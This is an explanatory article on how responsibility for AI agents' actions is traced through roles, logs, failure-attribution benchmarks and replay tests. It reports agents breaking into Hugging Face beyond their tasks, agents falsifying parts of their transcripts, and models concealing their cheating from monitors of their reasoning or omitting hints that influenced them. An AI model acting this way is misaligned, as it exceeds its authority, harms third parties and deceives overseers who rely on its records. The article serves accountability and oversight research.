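# Tracing responsibility for what an AI system does: instructed and self-directed behaviour

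## Reactive and self-directed behaviour, and the three human roles

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system pays the wrong account, deletes a customer's files or gives dangerous advice, tracing responsibility means identifying the people whose choices, knowledge and control make them answerable for what it did. Those people usually fall into three groups: the developer who trained the model or built the product, the deployer who put it to use and set its limits, and the user who gave it a task. A judge may trace responsibility after a lawsuit, a regulator after a breach and a company's own engineers after an outage, though not always with the same aim.

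The question has become more pressing with AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that use tools to act over many steps with limited supervision. A chatbot leaves a person to act on its answer, whereas an agent can make bookings and purchases, delete files and send messages itself. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether this makes the responsible people harder to find or only changes where to look for them.

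### Four senses of responsibility

Much of that disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which covers several relations between a person and a harm. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish these relations.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. A person has it if something they did contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues require only that it was *a* cause, meaning a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The user who typed the request, the deployer who handed over the password and the developer who trained the model can all meet this condition at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. They caused it,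 but if they had no reason to expect an explosion, it is doubtful that they deserve blame.

Moral responsibility is the kind that makes blame fitting. Philosophers usually hold that it requires a person to have acted freely (the control condition) and to have been aware of what they were doing and what might result (the knowledge condition). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He may not have one if he ignored a caution sign above the button, because most philosophers hold that ignorance does not fully excuse someone who is to blame for their ignorance.

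Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some require that he expected this kind of injury, while others require only that he expected someone might get hurt. The usual compromise is foreseeability, which means that a person could reasonably have expected this kind of outcome when they acted. The dispute matters for AI because a firm that gives an agent access to its bank account can easily foresee that money may be lost, but can rarely foresee how. The firm nearly always meets the knowledge condition if a general expectation of loss is enough, but often does not if it must have foreseen the particular kind of failure.

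Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a parliament. On the definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, which *No One to Blame* (2026) adopts, the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives the forum three matching powers: to request information, to discuss it and to sanction. A hospital whose software puts emergency patients in the wrong order owes its inspector an explanation even if nobody on the staff did anything blameworthy. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something else, namely deserving resentment, blame or a demand for an apology.)

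Legal liability exposes a person or company to punishment or to a duty to pay compensation. In negligence, the most common liability claim in common-law countries, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm that the duty was meant to cover. A party can also be liable without being at fault. Strict liability requires compensation without proof of fault, and vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong done by another acting on its behalf. For example, a shop can owe damages to a cyclist whom its delivery driver carelessly knocked down, even if the manager did nothing wrong.

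Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for both blame and liability but sufficient for neither. Vicarious liability is hard to reconcile with the first claim, since the shop can be liable for harm that its driver caused. The second claim holds, and it is more useful to an investigator because it means that finding a cause only narrows down who might be to blame or liable.

On this scheme, an AI system can cause harm but cannot be blameworthy or liable. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and they argue that such systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Responsibility therefore has to be traced beyond the system to people. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view, that a language model is responsible for accepting and answering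 prompts because it could decline. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does corporations, which it can fine or break up. Even then, responsibility would still have to be traced to people, because somebody would have to pay a fine imposed on software.

### Developer, deployer and user

Each of the three human roles affects the system at a different layer. The developer shapes it through training and product design, including the behaviour that training rewarded, the tools the product can call and the tests run before release. The deployer configures it with standing instructions, tools, credentials, limits and approval rules, and the user directs it through the request.

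Suppose a travel agency offers its customers a booking agent. An AI company trained the model and sells access to it. The agency wrote the standing instructions, including one to buy refundable fares only, and supplied a payment card. A customer asks for a flight to Lisbon on Friday. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket, the cause may be a customer request that left no other option, a badly worded instruction from the agency, or a model that tends to drop instructions when they get in the way of finishing a task.

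Other things shape an act besides these three layers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a user's prompt is only one of several instructions an agent receives, alongside the standing instructions, text the model has generated, tool results and messages from other agents. An outsider can also plant instructions in material the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. The person who most deserves blame may then hold none of the three roles.

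Knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that developers know their models' limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may know nothing of the faults found by others further up the chain. The recipient, at the far end, experiences the system's action but had no part in producing it. The parties may therefore together have all the knowledge needed to satisfy the moral condition, even though no single party has enough of it.

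One firm can hold all three roles, as when an AI company's engineers use its agent to look after its own servers. Several firms can also share a role. Reed and colleagues describe chains with more than one deployer, working in sequence or in parallel, as when a software house adapts a model for bookkeeping and an accountancy practice then sets the spending limits. A firm that retrains a model for its own trade becomes a developer with respect to that change, even if it thinks of itself as a customer. Reed and colleagues' terms differ from those in the European Union's AI Act, which calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer".

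### Who set the goal and who chose the means

How far back a trace has to go depends on which decisions the people in those roles left to the system. Behaviour is reactive when people supply the goal and most of the means, and the system carries them out in response to an input. It is self-directed when the system chooses important means, or the goal itself, without being told to. The difference is one of degree, since even a chatbot following strict instructions chooses its own words. The key question for a trace is whether a person made the particular choice that caused the damage.

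There are three cases, distinguished by who set the goal and who chose the means. To study them, Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and customers lose money. Participants then rated the user and the system from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it.

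| Goal and means | What happens in the story | Cause (user / AI) | Blame (user / AI) | Foreseeability (user / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the human's | User tells the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
| Goal the human's, means the system's | User asks the AI to make money; it picks hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| Both the system's | AI comes to seek influence, infers that it needs money and picks hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |

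Judgements reverse once the system chooses the means, but change little when it also chooses the goal. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in causal ratings between the two versions in which the system chose the means. Part of the reversal is explained by the user's wrongdoing, which changes along with the system's freedom, because a user who orders a hack is a criminal and one who asks for money is not. The ratings also measure whom ordinary people blame, which is a separate question from who deserves blame. Carro and Lagnado think such intuitions matter because legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

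Accounts differ on how often a system sets its own goals. Reed and colleagues separate goal autonomy, which they say only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the freedom to choose the means, which the user grants to the agent. On their account, no system has both. Chai and Railton are more cautious, saying that people specify most goals "for now" and the system fills in sub-goals and plans. A passenger names a destination and the driverless taxi works out the route, since a taxi that needed instructions for every turn would be of little use. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket might check showtimes, read reviews and recall what its user liked before, none of which the user mentioned. A long enough chain of sub-goals can lead a system to do something the user would never have asked for, and it then becomes hard to distinguish means from goals.

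Computer scientists drew a similar distinction earlier. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of research on software agents, listed four properties of an agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. It defined reactivity as responding in good time to changes in the environment, and pro-activeness as taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal. In one of its imagined scenes, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and, "without prompting", starts looking into travel. Some researchers of the period built purely reactive machines. Rodney Brooks's robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran on layers of simple behaviours such as avoiding obstacles, without the explicit reasoning that other AI systems relied on. Others combined the two approaches, as in Innes Ferguson's TouringMachines design, where one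 layer handled sudden events while another made plans.

Wooldridge and Jennings treated the same agent as both reacting and taking the initiative. By "reactive" they meant that a machine responds to its surroundings. A robot that swerves round a chair is reactive in their sense no matter who wanted it to swerve, but tracing responsibility requires knowing which person wanted what.

A single system can pass through all three cases within an hour. Suppose an office manager tells a bookkeeping agent at 10:00 to pay one named invoice from one named account. At 10:20 she asks it to clear the month's overdue bills, and the agent decides which suppliers to pay first and which account to use. By 10:50 it has begun moving spare cash into a savings product that nobody mentioned. The model, configuration and user are the same throughout, so an investigator learns very little about any one payment from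 the label "autonomous" and needs evidence about a particular act to place it on the scale.

### The claims in dispute

Many writers start from the idea that reactive behaviour can be traced to people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), for example, describes the familiar view that we typically hold operators responsible for what unintelligent machines do. The idea is more defensible if the person responsible need not be the user. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract did not determine a false sentence in the summary, which may owe more to the model's training. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* therefore goes too far when it treats agents that are not autonomous as fully determined by their users.

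A second claim is that traceability, the ability to follow an act back to answerable people, weakens as systems acquire stable goals and the ability to plan. A stable goal is one the system keeps pursuing across different instructions, settings and obstacles. Planning means choosing a sequence of steps expected to produce a given outcome, and revising it when a step fails. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation makes people responsible for what they control, on the assumption that they can predict the risks, and that an agent that picks and changes its own means undermines both prediction and control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* reaches a similar conclusion because no party has complete control of an agent. However, complete control is a very demanding standard, which no employer meets with staff. Reed and colleagues anticipate this comparison and reply that agents are less predictable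 than employees because they do not reach decisions as people do.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) also predicts that the gap will widen with autonomy, unless developers build in foundations such as verifiable identity and reliable authentication. If that is right, some of the weakening comes from the lack of these foundations, and building them would reduce it.

Responsibility that the user loses does not automatically pass to the developer, although an opposing view holds that responsibility only moves from one party to another. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a statement on liability for AI harms in English private law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can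 do without human input. Carro and Lagnado similarly found that participants judged the developer highly causal when the story included one, and rated the user as less of a cause than before. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the panel also concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms.

The other rival view is that autonomy changes nothing. Its plainest expression is California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still make much of the same argument, because they may present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and a system's freedom to choose its own means helps them most on foreseeability.

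Both rival views draw their best support from liability law, where a legislature can decide who pays. Blame, however, depends on whether a person knew of the danger and had the power to prevent it, which no rule can change. Responsibility for compensation may therefore pass smoothly from one party to another while blame diminishes. To find out whether blame has also shifted in a given case, an investigator has to ask whether, as the user's knowledge and control shrink, someone further up the chain has enough of both. If no one does, the case is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it.

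## Recovering the record of what the system did

An investigator has to establish what happened before judging whether anyone had enough knowledge and control to be responsible for it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent was moving the firm's spare cash into a savings product that turns out to be worthless. The bank statement shows the transfers, but not whether anyone asked for them. The firm, the company that sold it the agent and the company that trained the model each hold part of that evidence, and possibly none of them has enough to explain the loss.

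### The records to ask for

A sensible order begins with what people fixed before the agent started work and moves on to what happened during the run.

| Record | What it can show about a person's part | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whose model acted, and which tests and known faults applied to it | Why the model chose this act |
| Standing instructions | What the deployer allowed, forbade or never addressed | Whether the model followed them |
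| User messages | What the user asked for and disclosed | What the user expected the agent to do to get there |
| Tool calls | The exact action, its time and its details | Who wanted it |
| Credentials used | Whose authority the agent acted under | Whether that person knew of this use |
| Approvals | Who accepted which step, and when | Whether they understood it |
| Memory | Which earlier session or document supplied an idea | Whether anyone expected the agent to reuse it |
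| Hand-offs | What one agent asked another to do | What happened inside the other company's system |

Investigators need the model version first because they cannot rerun the agent without it. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its product name, so the name alone is not enough to identify the version, and a deployer who changed nothing may see different behaviour from one week to the next. Rerunning the right version shows only how likely a behaviour is, because a model's output is usually partly random. If the agent buys the savings product in 18 of 20 reruns, something in the model or its instructions made the purchase likely, but the investigator learns much less if it does so only once.

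Tool calls are the best evidence of what the agent did, because another computer often holds a matching entry. For example, an investigator can check a transfer in the agent's log against the bank's record. This check matters when an agent can tamper with its log. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

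Credentials and approvals can help link an action to a person, though both can mislead. If six employees and an agent share one password, the log doesn't show which of them used it. An approval is stronger evidence when the log also includes what the approver saw. A manager who accepted a transfer two seconds after the request appeared probably didn't read the request, and if the screen showed only "routine treasury operation", the manager would have learned little by reading it.

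Investigators can easily overlook an agent's memory. Many agents save notes from one session and use them in another, so an act may have been shaped by someone other than the person who set the task. The office manager asked the agent only to clear the month's bills, but a colleague may have told it in March that idle cash ought to earn interest. To find out, the investigator needs the memory as it stood at 10:50 on the day the agent acted, and an agent that overwrites its notes may have destroyed that version.

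All these records describe what passed through the system. Evidence of what people knew is more likely to be in test reports, emails and the minutes of meetings at which someone decided to accept a risk. In *What's my role?*, a study of safety-critical AI, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) judged it infeasible to document and link every human decision that could affect safety, so they proposed mapping the main roles and tasks in advance. Such a map shows who was supposed to test the transfer limits, but not whether they did it well.

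### Agent identifiers and traces

A detailed log of actions may not show whose agents took them, as happened when Hugging Face was hacked. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were behind the hack, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

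To be useful for tracing responsibility, an agent identifier has to link a particular running agent to its model version, its developer, its deployer and the person or account whose authority it is using. It also needs a cryptographic key so that third parties can check the claim, because any agent could announce another agent's name. Even a verified identifier proves only that someone used the right key, which may have been stolen.

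No common scheme is in place yet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists largely of questions, including what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys. Until April 2, NIST also sought comments on auditing and non-repudiation, which means a party cannot later deny having taken an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a November talk on NIST's next steps.

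A temporary identifier lets investigators isolate one task, but it is useless a year later unless someone kept the register that links it to a company. A fixed identifier builds up a history that may reveal earlier warnings, though it mixes many users' tasks under one label.

Logging standards are further along. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, provides a common format for traces, which record a task as it passes through several programs. Each operation has its own ID, a start and end time, and the ID of the operation that triggered it. All the operations in a trace also share one ID for the whole task. The trace of a delegated task therefore forms a tree, with the user's request at the root and the agent's calls to models, tools and other agents branching from it. An investigator can start from the damaging payment and work back towards the request.

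The project has also published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points under standard names. They do not require firms to turn tracing on, and recording the text of prompts and answers is optional because it often contains private information. A firm can therefore follow the conventions faithfully and have proof that the agent called the payment tool at 10:50, but none of the words that led to the call. Given these gaps, Anita Srinivasan is generous when she describes the conventions, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, as essentially the tracing infrastructure that liability analysis would require.

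### A task passed between three companies

Records are hardest to join up when they belong to different companies. Srinivasan considers a case in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which then calls a third's. Suppose the travel agency from the earlier example uses a booking agent built by company X and instructed to make only refundable bookings. A customer asks for a weekend in Lisbon, and the agent passes the hotel search to an accommodation agent run by company Y. Y's agent finds a cheap room and has a payment agent run by company Z pay for it. The customer cancels and discovers that the room was non-refundable.

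X's log contains the customer's request and the agency's rule. It may also contain the message X's agent sent to Y, which asked for a central hotel under €300 and left out the rule about refunds. If X recorded only that its agent delegated a task, the log doesn't show this omission, and the record already has a gap at the first hand-off.

Y's log begins with that message. It contains neither the customer's words nor the agency's rule, so Y's agent appears to have done exactly what it was asked. Z's log contains only a valid credential, an amount and a payee. If Y's software gave the task a new trace number before calling Z, nothing in the two logs shows that they concern the same booking, and someone has to match them by time and amount.

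Each company can thus produce a record in which its own agent did nothing wrong. The agency is also poorly placed to collect these records. It has a contract with X but perhaps none with Z, and Srinivasan points out that a deployer may not know which agents others called on its behalf. Y's agent chose Z's agent while the task was running, so no human selected that combination.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every hand-off of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Without this record, she argues, a court has no evidence for dividing fault. In the Lisbon case those four items would be enough to find where the rule disappeared, but not to establish whether X already knew that its agent tended to drop rules when delegating. The list also omits the deployer, although the agency's decision to let its agent delegate freely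 may matter as much as anything X built. Srinivasan says that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged but gives no figures, so it is uncertain how often an investigator will have no record to work from.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. An injured person often has years to bring a claim, so a firm can comply with the Act and still delete the logs before anyone asks for them.

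The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person's face out of camera footage. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Recording who checked the output would help in tracing almost any AI system's acts, but the Act does not require it for a recruitment tool, for example.

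The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Neither the booking agent nor the bookkeeping agent would ordinarily count as high-risk anyway. For accidents like theirs, an investigator depends on logs that firms kept by choice, under a contract or because another law required them to.

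### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete record may run to thousands of entries, which people are slow to read, so researchers have tried to get language models to find the fault. They call this task automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, the usual starting point. It is built from 184 failures by 127 systems in which several agents cooperate to answer real-world questions.

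The benchmark attributes each failure to its earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures with the agent and step at fault. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

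Zhang and colleagues then asked a model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, to find the same agent and step. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly picked which half contained the mistake. The figures below are averages across hand-built and automatically generated systems, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question.

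| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Naming the agent is easier than naming the exact step because an agent may act many times in one log, so a judge can pick the wrong action and still name the right agent. The best method beat guessing by less than three percentage points at identifying the exact step. Accuracy on steps fell close to zero in the longest logs, which ran from 93 to 130 steps. GPT-4o is now an old model and current models would probably do better, but the benchmark's logs are also short compared with those of agents that work for days.

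Work in 2026 suggests that incomplete logs caused part of the difficulty. Many earlier logs contained only outputs, but TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), also includes each agent's inputs and the context in which it ran. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that using these full traces improved results by up to 76.5%. This is the most practical finding for anyone deciding which records to keep, and it supports Srinivasan's demand that hand-off records include the instructions an agent received.

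Other researchers have tried to address the shortage of reliable labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. The cause is therefore known in advance, and experts do not need to agree on it. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the benchmark contains cues that reveal where the error was inserted. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with the language model GPT-4.1, but only because it did better on inserted errors and worse on mistakes that agents had made themselves. A high score on artificial failures is therefore weak evidence that a method can explain a real accident.

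Some failures may have no single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 cases that experts labelled from more than one perspective, and it scores attribution methods allowing for ambiguity. This is closer to legal practice, where opposing experts often interpret the same log differently.

All these benchmarks use "responsible" only in the causal sense, and Who&When's candidates are software agents rather than people. If the agency's badly written standing instruction caused the failure, Who&When cannot identify it as the cause, because it came before step one. The methods also do better across many failures than on single cases. Zhang and colleagues found that all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often across the hand-built system's failures. That helps an engineer decide which component to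 repair, but it is less useful to a court deciding who is responsible for a single accident.

### How far to believe the system's own account

Asking the agent why it moved the money takes seconds, but the answer is weak evidence. The model generates the explanation afterwards from whatever remains of the session, and it can sound plausible whether or not it matches the actual cause. The reasoning that many models write out before acting, known as chain of thought, is better evidence because it can influence the act. Researchers have tested how reliable this reasoning is by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

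In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions and justified the choice on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions for models trained to reason at length. In cases where the model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may report what influenced their answers more or less often, possibly depending on how their developers trained them.

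Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model hid its intentions and kept cheating. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 13, 2026) describes an accidental case. During one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. By Google's figures, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated its improvement. An investigator should therefore ask the developer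 whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning, because the deployer and user are unlikely to know.

An admission in an agent's transcript is stronger evidence than the absence of one. In the Hugging Face case, METR found agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. This makes it hard to argue that they had misunderstood the assignment. A transcript with no such passage proves little either way. A bad act alone also doesn't establish why the system did it. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* notes that researchers who looked more closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

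### Who gets to see the records

The developer usually holds the model, the training data and much of the reasoning, but may itself be at fault. On July 28, 2026, METR set out how independent researchers could investigate serious incidents. It wanted them to lead the investigations, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder reports that METR asked for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved, and automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, which could link an act to particular choices by the developer. It acknowledged that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

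METR got valuable but narrower access from OpenAI. Between July 29 and August 16, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a store of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI set the dates in scope, and its own investigation process and planned fixes were off limits. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. They also had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

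OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that its investigators knew harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. The investigators say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

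Since then some evaluators have sought a standing presence inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, because incidents like the one at Hugging Face arise long before a finished model is ready for testing. In October the AI company Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). Evaluators with access may still be unable to publish what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research rather than an accident, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose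 that evidence had been redacted.

These arrangements all depend on the developer's consent, and none of them gives records to the person who suffered the loss. Public authorities have stronger powers. Article 21 of the AI Act, for instance, lets a regulator demand a high-risk system's logs from its developer. A private claimant can ask a court to order disclosure, but usually has to identify a defendant first. The customer with the non-refundable room in Lisbon would probably start with the travel agency, which may never have heard of company Z.

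## Testing whether the behaviour was instructed or self-directed

Suppose a complete record shows that an office manager asked a bookkeeping agent to clear the month's bills, and that half an hour later the agent moved the firm's spare cash into a savings product. The record doesn't show whether the agent would have moved the cash anyway if the request had been worded differently or its standing instructions had been different. To find out, an investigator has to run the episode again with the request or the instructions changed.

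### The replay test

The investigator first defines the act narrowly enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened, for example "the agent transfers money to an account that nobody named". She then restores the conditions of the original episode, including the model version, standing instructions, memory and messages, but replaces the bank with a copy so that the replays cannot move real money. She runs the episode many times without changing anything else to get a baseline rate for the act.

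After that, she changes one layer at a time and leaves the other two unchanged. She replaces the request with a neutral version that sets the same task without anything that might have prompted the act. She replaces the configuration with a plain set of instructions and permissions for the same job. She replaces the model with a different one in the same product. If the act becomes rare when she changes a layer, that layer helped to cause it.

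Suppose two firms have lost money in the same way, and the investigator runs 200 replays per condition for each.

| What the investigator changes | First firm: replays with the act | Second firm: replays with the act |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| The request | 58 (29%) | 57 (28.5%) |
| The configuration | 8 (4%) | 55 (27.5%) |
| The model | 62 (31%) | 6 (3%) |

At the first firm, the agent moves the money about as often when the request is neutral or when another model is used. Only a different configuration nearly stops it, so the investigator should look at what the deployer wrote and allowed. At the second firm, changing the configuration makes little difference, but the act nearly disappears with another model, which points to a cause in the original model.

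The small differences in the table are probably due to chance. If the true rate is 30%, a batch of 200 replays will usually contain between 47 and 73 acts. Counts of 55 and 62 fall within that range, while 6 and 8 are far below it. With only 20 replays, the range is about 2 to 10, so a fall from six acts to two could easily be due to chance.

The first firm's result needs a second round of replays because a configuration has many parts. The original may have included a sentence telling the agent to keep idle cash productive, as well as permission to open accounts. The investigator should remove each separately. If the act disappears without the sentence, the deployer more or less instructed it. If it disappears only without the permission, the agent chose the act, though the deployer contributed by making it possible.

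Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy and would shift liability from user to developer as the level rises. Both agents could be at the same level, so grading them by their general autonomy would not have distinguished between the two firms.

### Where replays mislead

Several layers may each be necessary. If the counts were 60, 5, 8 and 6, changing any one layer would have prevented most of the losses, and the test would give no reason to call one of them the real cause. Nor could the falls be read as shares of responsibility, since each is around 90% and they add up to far more than 100%.

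Changing one layer at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the manager asked the agent to "make our money work harder" and the deployer's standing instructions included a similar request. If either was enough to produce the behaviour, removing only one would not change the rate, so the investigator has to remove both at once to see the effect. Testing every combination of three layers takes eight conditions, or 1,600 replays. That is manageable for a half-hour bookkeeping task but takes a lot of computation for an agent that works for a day or more.

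The choice of replacement model can also affect the count. A weaker model may never buy the savings product simply because it gets stuck on the invoices. Before treating a low count as evidence about the original model, the investigator should check that the replacement can make the purchase when told to.

Investigators cannot reproduce some episodes, because websites change, other companies' agents give different answers, and developers retire old models. They can have another model simulate the outside world's replies, though it may do so badly. They can also restart the episode just before the harmful act, which saves time and preserves more of the original. But the model's earlier steps are then in its context, and it may simply continue from them. A replacement model would also start from decisions that it might never have made.

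A model may also detect that it is being tested. It may then behave better than it did in real use, which is the usual worry, or worse, if it reasons that nothing it does can hurt anyone. A replay can therefore underestimate or overestimate how often the act would happen in real use.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Even when replays suggest that the behaviour came from the model, they do not show whether the model was pursuing a goal or making a mistake that it repeats 30% of the time. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the difference, mostly on toy problems.

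*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left once it has had a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stays the same when the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent, even though it stops the water.

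An investigator can apply this idea by changing the consequences of an act instead of the instructions. In the copied bank, the savings product could charge a fee larger than the interest it pays. If the agent sees the fee and leaves the cash alone, it was probably seeking the return. If it moves the cash anyway, a habit from training or a phrase in its instructions is a more likely explanation.

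Kenton and colleagues also consider a thermostat. If the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. The researchers say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because these systems stop adapting once training ends. This is a reason to look at the developer's choices even when the model seems purposeful. Agents built on language models are less clear-cut, since they can read about a change and adjust within a single session.

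MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask instead how well a goal predicts behaviour. Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To test the hypothesis that it is after cheese, they work out how cheese-seekers of every level of skill would behave, assuming as little else about them as possible, and pick the one that fits this mouse best. They score the fit by the average logarithm of the probability given to each thing the mouse did:

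0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A coin toss would score log 0.5, which is −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness with respect to cheese. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

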